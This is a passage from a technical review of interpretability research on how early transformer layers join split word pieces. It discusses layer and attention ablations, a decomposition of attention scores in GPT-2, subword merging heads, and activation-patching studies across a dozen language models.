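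Activation patching could test whether the damage from deleting layer 0 comes mainly from losing the massive activation. One would delete the layer but copy the first token's vectors from a normal run into every later layer, which should restore the activation. If the predictions largely recovered, the missing activation would explain most of the damage. The copied vectors could hardly bring back any information about split words, because the first token's vector is nearly the same for every text once the massive activation has formed.

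### Networks without word pieces

ResNets process images, not text, and their first layers are also fragile, so joining word pieces can't be the general reason. Kim and colleagues found something similar in ViT-B, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Removing attention from the first layer lowered accuracy far more than removing it from any later layer except the last.

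The exception is probably due to ViT-B's classifier, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, works directly from the output of the last layer. They also found that the first layer again had the largest gradient, but by a smaller margin than in language models. Subwords might explain the larger margin in language models, though the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

Image networks may still do something comparable to detokenization. An early layer could combine neighbouring patches into an edge or a shape, much as a language model combines `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`. The comparison with images therefore counts against the claim that first layers are fragile because tokenizers split words, but not against the broader idea that first layers matter because they combine neighbouring inputs.

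Results from protein models are less uniform. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 of these models from seven families. They treat each amino acid in a protein as one token, and the standard alphabet has only about 20 amino acids. So they have no split words to rejoin, although their early layers might still combine neighbouring amino acids.

The researchers skipped one layer at some positions and measured the change at others. In most model families, skipping an early layer had a larger effect than skipping a late one. The trend was especially regular in ProGen2 and ProGen3, which predict the next token as ordinary language models do. Their output changed steadily less as the skipped layer got deeper.

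Models that use context on both sides of a position were less regular. Several had a run of early layers that could be skipped with little effect, in addition to the usual run near the end. ESM3, which can read a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence, was the clearest exception. Its early layers affected the output least and its middle layers most.

Siji and colleagues explain ESM3 by suggesting that its early layers may mainly convert sequence and structure inputs into a common form, leaving most of the other work to later layers. Through roughly the first 60% of its layers, ESM3 represents the sequence and structure of the same protein in very similar ways, and after that the two representations diverge. If the explanation is right, early layers that convert the format of the input are not always fragile.

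These results are not directly comparable with those from deleting layers in GPT-2 and Pythia. Siji and colleagues left the layer running at the positions where they measured the effect, so they would miss damage that didn't spread to other positions. A layer that only reformatted the current token might therefore look unimportant. They also recorded the largest change over 40 proteins instead of the average, so one unusual protein could determine the result.

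### Removing only the first attention

Only attention brings in information from other positions, so removing it alone is a more specific test than deleting the whole layer. Kim and colleagues removed attention from one layer at a time in GPT-2 models of several sizes, leaving the MLP in place. Removing it from the first layer raised perplexity far more than removing it from any other layer.

The test was repeated on three Llama models, each with a different kind of text: Wikipedia articles for Llama 2, code for CodeLlama and image captions for the vision model. The last column is the average over all layers after the first.

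| Perplexity | Intact model | Without the first attention | Without one later attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.39 | 34.37 | 4.37 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 1.80 | 4.56 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 25.12 | 40.94 | 24.75 |

CodeLlama gives the clearest result, because removing a later layer's attention left its perplexity almost unchanged. The last figure in the Llama 2 row would mean that removing attention from a typical later layer improved the model by 40%, which is hard to believe. The later layers may have been scored on easier text. Kim and colleagues divide 34.37 by 4.37 and report a ratio of 7.9, but perplexity rose by a factor of 4.7 over the intact model. The first layer's attention stands out by either measure.

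These results count against the simplest version of the second-embedding explanation, in which layer 0 matters only because it reformats each token separately. The model performed much worse even though the MLP was still there to do the reformatting. But a perplexity of 34 is far from what nearly uniform predictions would produce, since guessing evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 vocabulary entries would give a perplexity of 32,000. If deleting all of layer 0 is as harmful in Llama 2 as in GPT-2 and Pythia, most of that damage must come from losing the MLP, or from losing both components at once.

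Kim and colleagues also trained models in which every layer's MLP receives the first layer's attention output instead of its own layer's. A GPT-2 model of this kind with 774 million parameters reached a perplexity of 17.55, compared with 17.75 for the standard design. When the later MLPs received neither attention output, perplexity was 17.98.

This suggests that the first attention output contains something that MLPs at many depths can use. A constant offset is unlikely to account for the gain, because a model can learn one without using attention. In a test on models that fill in masked words, passing on a later layer's attention output worked less well than passing on the first layer's. But the differences in perplexity are small, and Kim and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

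Removing attention still doesn't isolate information from other tokens. A head's output at position $i$ has two parts:

$$h_i = \alpha_{ii}\,W_O W_V\,x_i + \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j .$$

The first term depends on the current token's vector and can change its format, much as an MLP might. A head that gives 70% of its attention to the current position is mostly transforming that token. One could test what the earlier tokens contribute by keeping the first term and removing only the sum over earlier positions. Any remaining damage would come from losing those tokens, although the head's total output would also be smaller than usual.

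Removing the first layer's attention also changes the output of that layer's MLP in GPT-2 and Llama, where the MLP runs after attention, but not in Pythia, where the two run in parallel. A drop in Pythia's performance would therefore be clearer evidence that the model depends on the attention output itself.

Massive activations could also confound the result of removing attention. At the first position, attention can't bring in information from other tokens, but its output may still help point the vector in the direction that triggers the massive activation. Keeping attention at the first position and removing it everywhere else would control for this.

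Even with all these controls, the test would show only that the model needs early information from other tokens. That information might come from an earlier piece of the same word, or equally from the preceding whole word, which is often enough to suggest the next word.

### Damage on split words and on whole words

The clearest way to distinguish detokenization from the other explanations is to compare the damage on split words and whole words. If layer 0 matters mainly because it joins the pieces of split words, deleting it should harm predictions much more for those words than for whole ones. A wrong format or a lost attention sink should affect both.

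Averages over all positions can't show this difference directly, but they limit how much of the damage could be confined to split words. Suppose one position in five holds a later piece of a split word. If deleting layer 0 changed predictions only at those positions, the model's top choice would stay the same at at least 80% of all positions, and the change would be too small to call a collapse.

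The same calculation applies to Llama 2 7B, where removing the first attention raised the average loss by 1.54 nats. If the whole increase fell on one position in five, the loss there would rise by 7.7 nats, and the correct next token would typically become about 2,000 times less probable. Much more likely, predictions after whole words also get worse. Some of that damage may be indirect, because a prediction after a whole word can depend on split words earlier in the text.

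A direct comparison has to separate the last piece of a word from the pieces before it. At `astern`, the model has received all of "northeastern" and can form a vector for the whole word. At `he`, it has to predict `astern`, which requires information about `_n` and `ort` but not a representation of the finished word. Extra damage at `he` would show that the model needs the earlier pieces to predict the rest of the word, while extra damage at `astern` would be more direct evidence about whether it has joined the pieces.

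Word frequency is another difficulty, because tokenizers tend to split rare words, and predictions after a rare word may be easier to disturb for reasons unrelated to joining its pieces. Busigin and Pinter's method avoids this by comparing the same word whole and in pieces. One could delete the same layer for both forms and measure how far the two predictions diverge. Damage that affected both forms equally would largely cancel out, while deleting a layer that helps join the pieces should make the predictions diverge.

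This comparison would work poorly for layer 0. If deleting layer 0 makes the predictions in both runs nearly uniform, the two sets of predictions will be nearly the same, and the divergence between them could fall towards zero even if layer 0 had joined the pieces. The comparison suits layers 1 to 5 better, because deleting any one of them leaves most predictions intact. A rise in divergence after deleting one of these layers would be stronger evidence of detokenization than the much larger collapse caused by deleting layer 0, because a general loss of performance would be less likely to produce such a rise.

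## Attention patterns and weights that join word pieces

If detokenization occurs, the layers that join a word's pieces should contain heads that attend from the last piece to the tokens just before it, because the pieces are adjacent and only attention can carry information between them. This prediction can be checked without deleting any layers.

### Attention to nearby tokens

In 2024, Lad and colleagues measured local attention only over the previous five tokens. With that measure, attention sinks could explain part of the difference between early and late layers. The 2025 version of their paper uses windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Attention is again most local in the early layers, as expected if detokenization happens there.

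Comparing attention across several window sizes gives a measure of locality that sinks hardly affect. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 positions, so the nearest token gets 1% and the nearest 16 together get 16%. If a sink takes 90% of the attention, these shares fall to about 0.1% and 1.6%, but their ratio is still one to sixteen. For a head that gives half its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest evenly, the ratio is nearly nine to ten.

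Models also need local attention for purposes other than joining word pieces. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, as an essential part of induction. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. This works only if each position already holds a record of the token before it. Previous-token heads write that record, so a model would need them even if its vocabulary contained every word.

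Kaplan and colleagues included a control for such general uses. They ran 5,571 two-token words from 1,000 WikiText-103 documents through Llama 2 7B in their original context and averaged the attention from the second token to the first in each layer. The control was the average attention from single-token words to the preceding token.

Average attention to the previous token peaked in the first two or three layers for both split and single-token words, then fell, by up to 90% for split words. So early local attention is not specific to joining word pieces. But the peak was much higher for split words, and in later layers attention to the previous token was lower for split words than for single-token words.

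The reversal is more informative than the fall in attention because attention sinks can't easily explain it. Sinks would reduce attention to nearby tokens for every kind of word, but split words end up below single-token words. We would expect this if the last piece of a split word had already collected information from the earlier pieces.

The peak could also be higher because early heads attend more to any closely associated neighbour. The two pieces of a word predict each other better than two neighbouring words usually do. Common two-word phrases such as "New York" would be a stricter control. If they produced an equally high peak, the result would support detokenization in the broad sense, but not a mechanism specific to split words.

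### Heads that attend within a word

Averaging attention over a whole layer can hide a specialized head. In a layer with 32 heads, one head that gave all its attention to earlier pieces of the same word would raise the average by only about three percentage points.

Lad and colleagues looked for attention heads that join word pieces by comparing 16-token sequences whose last four tokens form a word with baseline sequences whose last four tokens do not. In head 5 of layer 2 in Pythia 2.8B, the last token of the word attended most to the word's first token and progressively less to the tokens after it. The baseline sequences did not show this pattern. They call this kind of head a "subjoiner" head.

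The order matters, because a head that simply favoured nearby tokens would attend most to the third piece. But in most tokenizers the first piece of a word also carries the preceding space, so this head may just be finding the most recent token that starts a word. That would help with joining pieces, but also with keeping track of where words begin.

The term comes from earlier work by Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, who looked for "subword merging heads" in Llama 2 7B. Researchers had first found heads of this kind in translation models. Ferrando and Voita did not rely on attention weights, which can mislead: a large weight on a short vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream. They measured the contributions themselves. If $y$ is the sum of all the vectors that arrive at a position, the influence of one of them, $z_j$, is proportional to

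$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z_j\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, if $y=(3,1)$ is the sum of $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the two influences are 3 and 1, or 75% and 25%.

A subword merging head must meet two conditions, each in at least 70% of the relevant cases. When the current token is a later piece of a word, more than half of the head's influence must come from earlier pieces of that word. When the current token is the first piece, the head must have almost no influence (0.005% at most).

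The second condition separates these heads from previous-token heads, which would often meet the first because the token before a later piece of a word always belongs to the same word. Using 1,000 sentences of web text, Ferrando and Voita found heads in the lower layers of Llama 2 that met both conditions and were among the most influential in their layers. This is better evidence than a local attention pattern, since a head that supported induction would have to work at first pieces too. But influence here measures only what a head adds to the residual stream at its layer, and later layers may not use it.

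A label such as "subjoiner" may also describe only one of a head's roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

### Splitting an attention score into six terms

An attention pattern depends on the input text. Kamoda and colleagues avoided choosing a text by working directly from the weights of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads in each layer. They analysed layer 0, where the input at position $i$ is the token's vector plus the position's vector, $e_i+p_i$.

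Before attention, the layer normalizes this input. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division by $\sigma_i$ can be absorbed into the matrices and biases that produce the queries and keys. With $\hat x_i=(e_i+p_i)/\sigma_i$, these become

$$q_i=W_Q\hat x_i+b_Q,\qquad k_j=W_K\hat x_j+b_K .$$

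The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the product of the query and the key:

$$q_i^\top k_j=\hat x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\hat x_j+b_Q^\top W_K\hat x_j+q_i^\top b_K .$$

To get attention weights, the head divides each score by 8 (the square root of 64, the dimension of its query vectors), takes the exponential, and scales the results to add up to one. The last term above is the same for every $j$, so it multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor. The scaling removes this factor, so the key bias $b_K$ has no effect on attention.

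Two terms remain. Writing $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ and $u=W_K^\top b_Q$, and substituting the embeddings for $\hat x$, gives

$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_i^\top M e_j+p_i^\top M p_j+p_i^\top M e_j+e_i^\top M p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}+\frac{u^\top e_j+u^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

| Term | Depends on | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^\top M e_j$ | Both tokens | In some heads, high for tokens that often occur together |
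| $p_i^\top M p_j$ | Both positions | Wavy, but higher for near positions |
| $u^\top p_j$ | Earlier position | Rises steadily towards the current position |
| $u^\top e_j$ | Earlier token | In several heads, closely related to the token's frequency |
| $p_i^\top M e_j$ | Current position, earlier token | Small effect |
| $e_i^\top M p_j$ | Current token, earlier position | Small effect |

To judge how much each term matters, they subtracted it from the scores, recomputed the attention weights, and measured the KL divergence between the original and recomputed weights. The first four terms in the table had larger effects than the others.

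The separation is not quite complete, because $\sigma_i$ depends on the token and the position together. This probably matters little for most positions, since token and position vectors are almost uncorrelated and the variance of the position vectors is nearly constant except at the two ends of the 1,024-token window.

### Which tokens have a high affinity

The first term is the most relevant to detokenization. For any current token, Kamoda and colleagues could calculate this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and rank them by it. When the current token is `iens`, the highest-ranked token in heads 4 and 7 is `_sap`, which makes "sapiens". `Al` ranks second in head 7, as in "Aliens". When the current token is `yo`, `Tok` ranks first in heads 3 and 7.

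The term also links whole words. In head 7, `_Korea` has the highest affinity for `_North`, and `_Einstein` for `_Albert`. For `_Jackson`, the main figure ranks `_Peter` first, ahead of `_Jesse` and `_Michael`, while a table in the appendix ranks `_Michael` first, though both rankings have the same top five tokens.

These differences in score can strongly affect attention. The values in head 7 range from −35 to 31. The head divides scores by 8 before taking exponentials, so a token at the top of this range would get nearly 4,000 times as much attention as one at the bottom if the other terms were equal.

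To check how typical the examples are, Kamoda and colleagues compared the rankings with how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the probability that a token that precedes the current one in the text has a higher affinity for it than a random token from the vocabulary. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

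Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 scored 0.88, head 11 scored 0.81 and head 6 scored 0.79. Five more heads scored between 0.55 and 0.73. The remaining four scored below 0.5, with head 5 lowest at 0.29. This means that in those four heads, a token's usual predecessors tend to have a lower affinity for it than random tokens do.

Head 1, at 0.40, scores highest when the two tokens are identical, so it would make `iens` attend to `iens` rather than `_sap`. It still ranks `_Barack` third for `_Obama`, so a single example can be misleading. Similarly, head 4 provides the `_sap` example and links `tarian` with `Liber`, but its average is only 0.69.

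Some of the high averages could come from heads that score common tokens highly whatever the current token is. The comma and `_the` precede many different tokens, so such a head would beat chance without representing any particular pair. One could test this by ranking the predecessors of `iens` with an unrelated token's affinities and measuring how far the AUROC drops.

The measure also counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, and most neighbouring tokens in English text belong to separate words. It provides good evidence that layer 0 of GPT-2 has learned which tokens occur together, but a score restricted to pairs within a word would better test whether the same heads specialize in joining split words.

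### How position favours near tokens

Token affinity doesn't depend on distance, apart from the small effect of position on $\sigma$. A `_Peter` in the previous paragraph has the same affinity for `_Jackson` as a `_Peter` immediately before it. To join the right tokens, the head must also attend more to nearby ones, and in GPT-2 this comes mainly from the two terms that involve only position and the bias.

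The term $u^\top p_j$ rises steadily with the position $j$. It doesn't depend on the current position, but it still favors nearby tokens, because attention reaches only backwards and the highest position available is always the nearest. If the term rose by 0.8 per position, each step back would reduce the attention weight by about 10%, and a token ten steps back would get 37% of the weight of the nearest one. In training, GPT-2 learned something similar to ALiBi, a rule built into some models that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

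The other term, $p_i^\top M p_j$, oscillates with $j$ but is also high near the current position. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and converted the sum into attention weights, the oscillation almost vanished and the weight concentrated on the nearest tokens.

They then compared these predictions with real attention at position 500 in OpenWebText. Head 7 behaved much as its position terms predicted. Head 1's position terms predicted that it would attend mostly to the current position, but it didn't, because its token affinities are large enough to override those terms. So the weights reliably predict attention only when the calculation includes all the large terms.

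Dividing by $\sigma_j$ can also make the first token an attention sink as early as layer 0. The first position's vector has an exceptionally large variance, and its raw scores are negative, so the division brings them closer to zero. A raw score of −40 would become −10 if $\sigma_j$ were 4. As the text gets longer, nearby tokens may score higher than the first token, so the same head can attend to the first token in a short text and to nearby tokens in a long one.

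### What the scores leave out

Together, these terms let layer 0 pick out a token that is both near and related. Joining word pieces requires this, but the scores determine only where a head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies, and the decomposition does not cover them. A head that attended mostly to `Liber` when the current token was `tarian` could be copying the identity of `Liber`, or only the fact that it is capitalized.

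Busigin and Pinter traced the joining of split words in Llama 2 to three attention heads. They found that exchanging the heads' attention patterns between two words had a negligible effect, while exchanging what the heads copied from the earlier piece had a large one. The patterns could still matter, since the heads may attend to the earlier piece in both words, in which case exchanging the patterns would change little. But a pattern can look right even when the model fails to put the word together.

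The position terms also apply to whole words, which have no pieces to collect. Kamoda and colleagues point out that a full account would have to explain how the model turns this attention off when it isn't needed. The subword merging heads in Llama 2 do become inactive at the first piece of a word, but this finding doesn't explain how the model turns them off.

The method is harder to apply to newer models. Llama and Pythia have no position vectors to separate out, because they rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The affinity between two tokens therefore varies with their distance, and each distance would need its own ranking. Llama 3 also has no biases in these matrices, which removes the two terms with $u$.

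The six terms also cannot describe layer 1 or any later layer, because the input there already contains the outputs of attention and MLPs. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that detokenization is not confined to layer 0, but suggest that one layer may capture its main mechanism in a model with only 12 layers. Findings from larger GPT-2 models raise some doubt about this. In the 36-layer GPT-2 Large and the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, Busigin and Pinter found that after layer 1, the vector at a word's last piece held very little of the information the model needs to reconstruct the word. It held most of that information only after layer 7. If GPT-2 Small works in a similar way, the affinities in layer 0 are at most the beginning of detokenization.

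## Tracing how split words are put together

Attention patterns and weights show where information about a word's earlier pieces could travel, but not whether the vector at the last piece comes to represent the whole word. Researchers can test this by following that vector from layer to layer. Kaplan and colleagues tried to read the word from it at each layer, while Busigin and Pinter copied parts of it between runs on different words. Both groups worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, but they concluded that words are assembled at quite different depths.

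### Telling words from scrambled pieces

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the model treats real words differently from strings of pieces that form no word. They took 10,000 words from a collection of books. Just over half of the words were two tokens long, and the rest were three or four. To make nonwords such as "nonwith", they shuffled pieces between words but kept typical endings, such as `ing`, at the end.

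At each layer, a probe labeled the vector at the last piece as a word or a nonword, based on the four most similar vectors in a training set. Its accuracy was little better than chance (50%) in the first few layers, rose rapidly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13.

The model might only detect that certain pieces often occur together. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of longer words, where the pieces so far occur together just as often but the word is incomplete. Accuracy there was only 61%. This suggests that the model recognises whole words, but the evidence isn't decisive, because the model has processed one fewer piece at that position and so has less information of any kind.

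### Reading the whole word from one vector

The probe shows that the model distinguishes words from nonwords, but not that it has identified the particular word. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues took words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, and so have their own input embeddings to compare against, and split them into two to five pieces. They kept 100 tokens of the original text before each word and looked for the vocabulary entry whose input embedding best matched the vector at the last piece. This is the logit lens with input embeddings in place of the output matrix, because the aim is to find the word just read rather than the next one.

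From about layer 8, the best match was often the original word, and the match rate peaked above 80% at layer 15. It then declined, possibly because the vector increasingly represented the next token. In all, 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. When the researchers instead split words by introducing typos, as in "develoment", the rate peaked at about 40%.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own, so they need a different readout. The researchers used Patchscopes. They gave the model a prompt to repeat a word twice, and where the word should be, they inserted the vector from the split word's last piece. The model then had to produce all the pieces of the word from that one vector. It did so in 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5–7.

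That is a stricter test than finding the nearest embedding, because the model has to use a kind of vector it never received as input in training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked, which is harder to interpret. The model may never form a single representation of those words, or it may form one that its first layers cannot process in place of an embedding. The method recovered more than 70% of the split words tried from English Wikipedia but only 16% of those from Arabic Wikipedia.

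Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the MLPs look up the whole word in a kind of internal lexicon. For split words such as "eating" (`eat` and `ing`), they set to zero the MLP outputs that best matched the whole word's embedding. The share of words they could read from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while zeroing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

This test is partly circular, because it removes exactly the vectors that point towards an embedding and then measures how well the stream matches that embedding. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. It answered 88% correctly, 74% after they removed random MLP outputs, and 41% after they removed those that matched the country's name. The capital is a different word from the country's name, so these outputs must affect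 more than the readout.

### Pairs of words that share a piece

Busigin and Pinter measure how well a model puts a split word back together using *canonicity*, the cosine similarity between the vector at the word's last piece and the vector for the same word as a single token, both taken after layer 30, the second-to-last layer. The model's top prediction agreed with its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. The word "shown" has a canonicity of 0.96 when split into `_sh` and `own`, but 0.29 when split into `_show` and `n`.

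They then built thousands of pairs in which one split succeeds, the other fails, and the two words share a piece.

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| Last | `_po` + `or` (0.91) | `_err` + `or` (0.48) |
| First | `_fo` + `lder` (0.94) | `_fo` + `od` (0.51) |

When two words share their last piece, the vector at that position starts out identical in both runs, so any later difference must have come through attention. When they share their first piece, the same information is available through attention in both runs, so the difference must come mainly from how the model combines that information with two different last pieces.

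The last piece could still change how strongly attention draws on the first one, so Busigin and Pinter compared the layer 1 attention outputs directly. The outputs' cosine similarity averaged 0.95 within pairs of words that share a first piece, against 0.74 for words with different first pieces, so attention produces nearly the same output for both words in a pair.

The main experiment is activation patching. Busigin and Pinter copy one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, let the model finish, and compare the result with the *successful* word. If the attention output from `_po` and `or` replaces the one in the run on `_err` and `or`, for instance, they check how much the final vector resembles "poor". They report the fraction of the gap that the copy closes:

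$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}}-c_{\text{failed}}},$$

where each $c$ is a similarity to the successful word. Copying the layer 1 attention output in pairs with the same last piece raised the average from 0.44 to 0.69, while the successful runs scored 0.91. The copy therefore closed 0.25 of a gap of 0.47, or 53%. No component before layer 1 had any effect, and none after it had as large an effect.

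In pairs with the same first piece, copying the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the layer 1 MLP's output closed 53%. So in Llama 2, layer 1 attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

Copying the attention output also raised agreement with the model's top prediction for the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% for the successful splits. When the copied output came from an unrelated word, agreement was 3.9%, so the improvement depends on which word the output comes from and is not explained by disturbing the failed run.

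Attention in layer 1 also carries information between whole words, as in "the cat" and "a cat". Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment on ordinary pairs like these. Such pairs have no single-token form, so for this comparison they measured similarity to the layer 30 vector from the successful or source run. Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words.

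This is good evidence that layer 1 attention does more for split words than general mixing. The size of the contrast is less certain, because Busigin and Pinter selected the split words for a large difference in canonicity and could not select the ordinary pairs the same way. Names such as "Neil Young" would make a stricter control.

### What the heads send and what the MLP adds

Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 carry most of the signal. Copying the output of head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and copying heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Copying all three closed 39%, which is more than the sum of those two effects, so the heads evidently work better together.

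The vectors these heads write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, so these heads don't produce the finished word themselves. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a small nudge that the MLP needs to build the word.

The MLP plays a larger part, but removing its output in a single layer only partly reduces canonicity. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece lowered the canonicity of successful words from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any layer's MLP. Doing the same in layer 0 caused a similar drop. Beyond layer 3, removing any one MLP's output left canonicity above 0.93.

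Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by a factor $\alpha$ from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly until $\alpha=1$ and then fell. They argue that this rules out the lookup that Kaplan and colleagues propose, since a lookup should produce a sudden step. But $\alpha$ scales the output after the MLP has computed it. If the MLP had looked up a stored vector $v$, the stream would contain $x+\alpha v$, which also turns smoothly towards $v$ as $\alpha$ increases. A better test would change the MLP's *input* gradually, for instance by blending the attention outputs for `_po` and `_err`, and record whether its output changes gradually or jumps.

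### Longer words

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Busigin and Pinter took pairs of words that differ only in the first piece and copied the entire residual stream at the last piece from one word to the other after a given layer. In Llama 2, the copy closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, by layer 5 for three-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words.

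The distance between the differing piece and the last piece matters, as well as the word's length. When three-piece words differed only in the middle piece, the copy closed 80% of the gap by layer 3 instead of layer 5. This is surprising at first, because attention can reach any earlier position in one step.

The explanation seems to be that the middle pieces pass information along. For example, "anticipation" and "participation" are split into `_ant` or `_part` followed by `ic`, `ipa` and `tion`. The middle pieces are the same in both words, so their vectors can differ only because of information from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter replaced the middle vectors of a successful run with those from the failed one and measured the loss at the last piece. In five-piece words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this range shifted about one layer later with each position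 along the word.

Replacing all the middle vectors at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. These percentages understate the effect, because even a failed split keeps some similarity to the other word. Still, much of the signal survived, so the last piece must also receive information directly from the first. In five-piece words, replacing the middle vectors together did 1.6 times as much damage as the total from replacing each one separately, which suggests that each partly compensates when another is replaced.

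### The same process at different depths

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families. In all twelve, attention gathered information from the earlier piece, and MLPs in the same or slightly later layers combined it with information from the last piece. The number of layers this took varied widely between models. The last three columns of the table give the first layer after which copying the residual stream at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

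| Model | Layers | Position method | Gap closed after layer 1 (two pieces) | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | Rotary | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | Rotary | 74.0% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 62.2% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Rotary | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | Rotary | 59.9% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | Rotary | 51.9% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
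| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 25.8% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | Learned | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 4.0% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

"Rotary" models, like Llama, rotate queries and keys, and "learned" models, like GPT-2, add position vectors. For two-piece words, all the rotary models reach 80% by layer 3, while the learned models reach it between layers 5 and 10.

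Model size doesn't explain the difference between models, since Pythia 410M is much faster than OPT 6.7B. The training text and tokenizer don't explain it either. GPT-J and GPT-Neo were both trained on the Pile and use GPT-2's tokenizer, yet after layer 1 the copy closes 83% of the gap in one and 4% in the other.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary head can pick out the previous position in one step, whereas a model with learned positions must first work out how far apart two tokens are. They haven't tested this. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 Small, which uses learned positions, makes the explanation somewhat less obvious, because the position terms in layer 0 already favour nearby tokens. But favouring nearby tokens is not the same as selecting exactly one, so the explanation could still be right.

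The five models with learned positions are also not five independent cases, because they come from three families and share a tokenizer. One could test the explanation by training pairs of models that differ only in their position method and tracing split words through both. Garcia trained such pairs to study layer swaps.

### Why the two studies give different depths

In Llama 2 7B, Busigin and Pinter find that the model has mostly combined the pieces of a two-piece word by layer 2, but Kaplan and colleagues cannot reliably read artificially split words until about layer 8, and read them best at layer 15. The results differ mainly because patching and readouts measure different things.

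After Busigin and Pinter copy the residual stream at layer 2, the model still has 29 layers to run. They find the depth at which the last position holds enough information for those remaining layers to finish putting the word together, whereas Kaplan and colleagues find the depth at which the vector resembles the word's input embedding.

Suppose the vector at `or` after layer 2 has a similarity of 0.3 to the embedding of `or` and 0.1 to the embedding of "poor". A readout that picks the closest embedding returns `or`. It will keep returning `or` until later layers make the vector more similar to "poor", which they could do without any more information from `_po`. In that case, we would expect a weak signal like the one Busigin and Pinter found in the three heads.

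Other differences between the studies probably matter less. Kaplan and colleagues used words of up to five pieces, but even six-piece words reach the 80% mark by layer 6. They also kept the preceding text, but found similar trends without it. Selection may play some part, since Busigin and Pinter copied from splits that the model handles well, which it may assemble sooner than average.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between use and readability in text split into single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, they used the input embeddings to count how many of the original tokens they could read from each layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, they could read about a quarter of the tokens in early layers and most of the rest only from the middle layers onwards.

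They then removed the part of the residual stream that points towards each original token, from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped sharply when the removal started early, but changed little when it started after the later rise. The model had therefore finished using much of this information before most of the tokens became readable. Blocking attention between the characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced the number of readable tokens in all three main models, which also suggests that the characters are joined early.

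The same study shows why readout scores are hard to compare between models. On easy science questions, Yang and colleagues could read at most 54% of the tokens from Qwen2.5 7B and 70% from Llama 3.2 3B. Yet splitting the text into characters lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 35.8 for Llama. Qwen may represent the words in a form that the input embeddings don't match well.

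After layer 2, Llama 2's vectors already contain information that helps predict whether a split will succeed. When Busigin and Pinter trained a linear probe on these vectors, it ranked a successful split above a failed one about 94% of the time. That figure overstates the probe's accuracy because they left out the middle 60% of cases. The probe may also have relied partly on the last piece alone, since a single letter such as `n` or `d` often signals failure. No test word appeared in the training set, but the same last piece could appear in both sets.

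### Words that the tokenizer always splits

The most serious limit of Busigin and Pinter's experiments is that every word in them is normally a single token. The experiments need the single-token form as a reference, so they cannot include the rare words, technical terms and names that most need assembling. In Llama 2's training data, "poor" would hardly ever have appeared as `_po` and `or`, whereas a split name appears as the same pieces every time. The model may have learned a quicker or different way to assemble such names.

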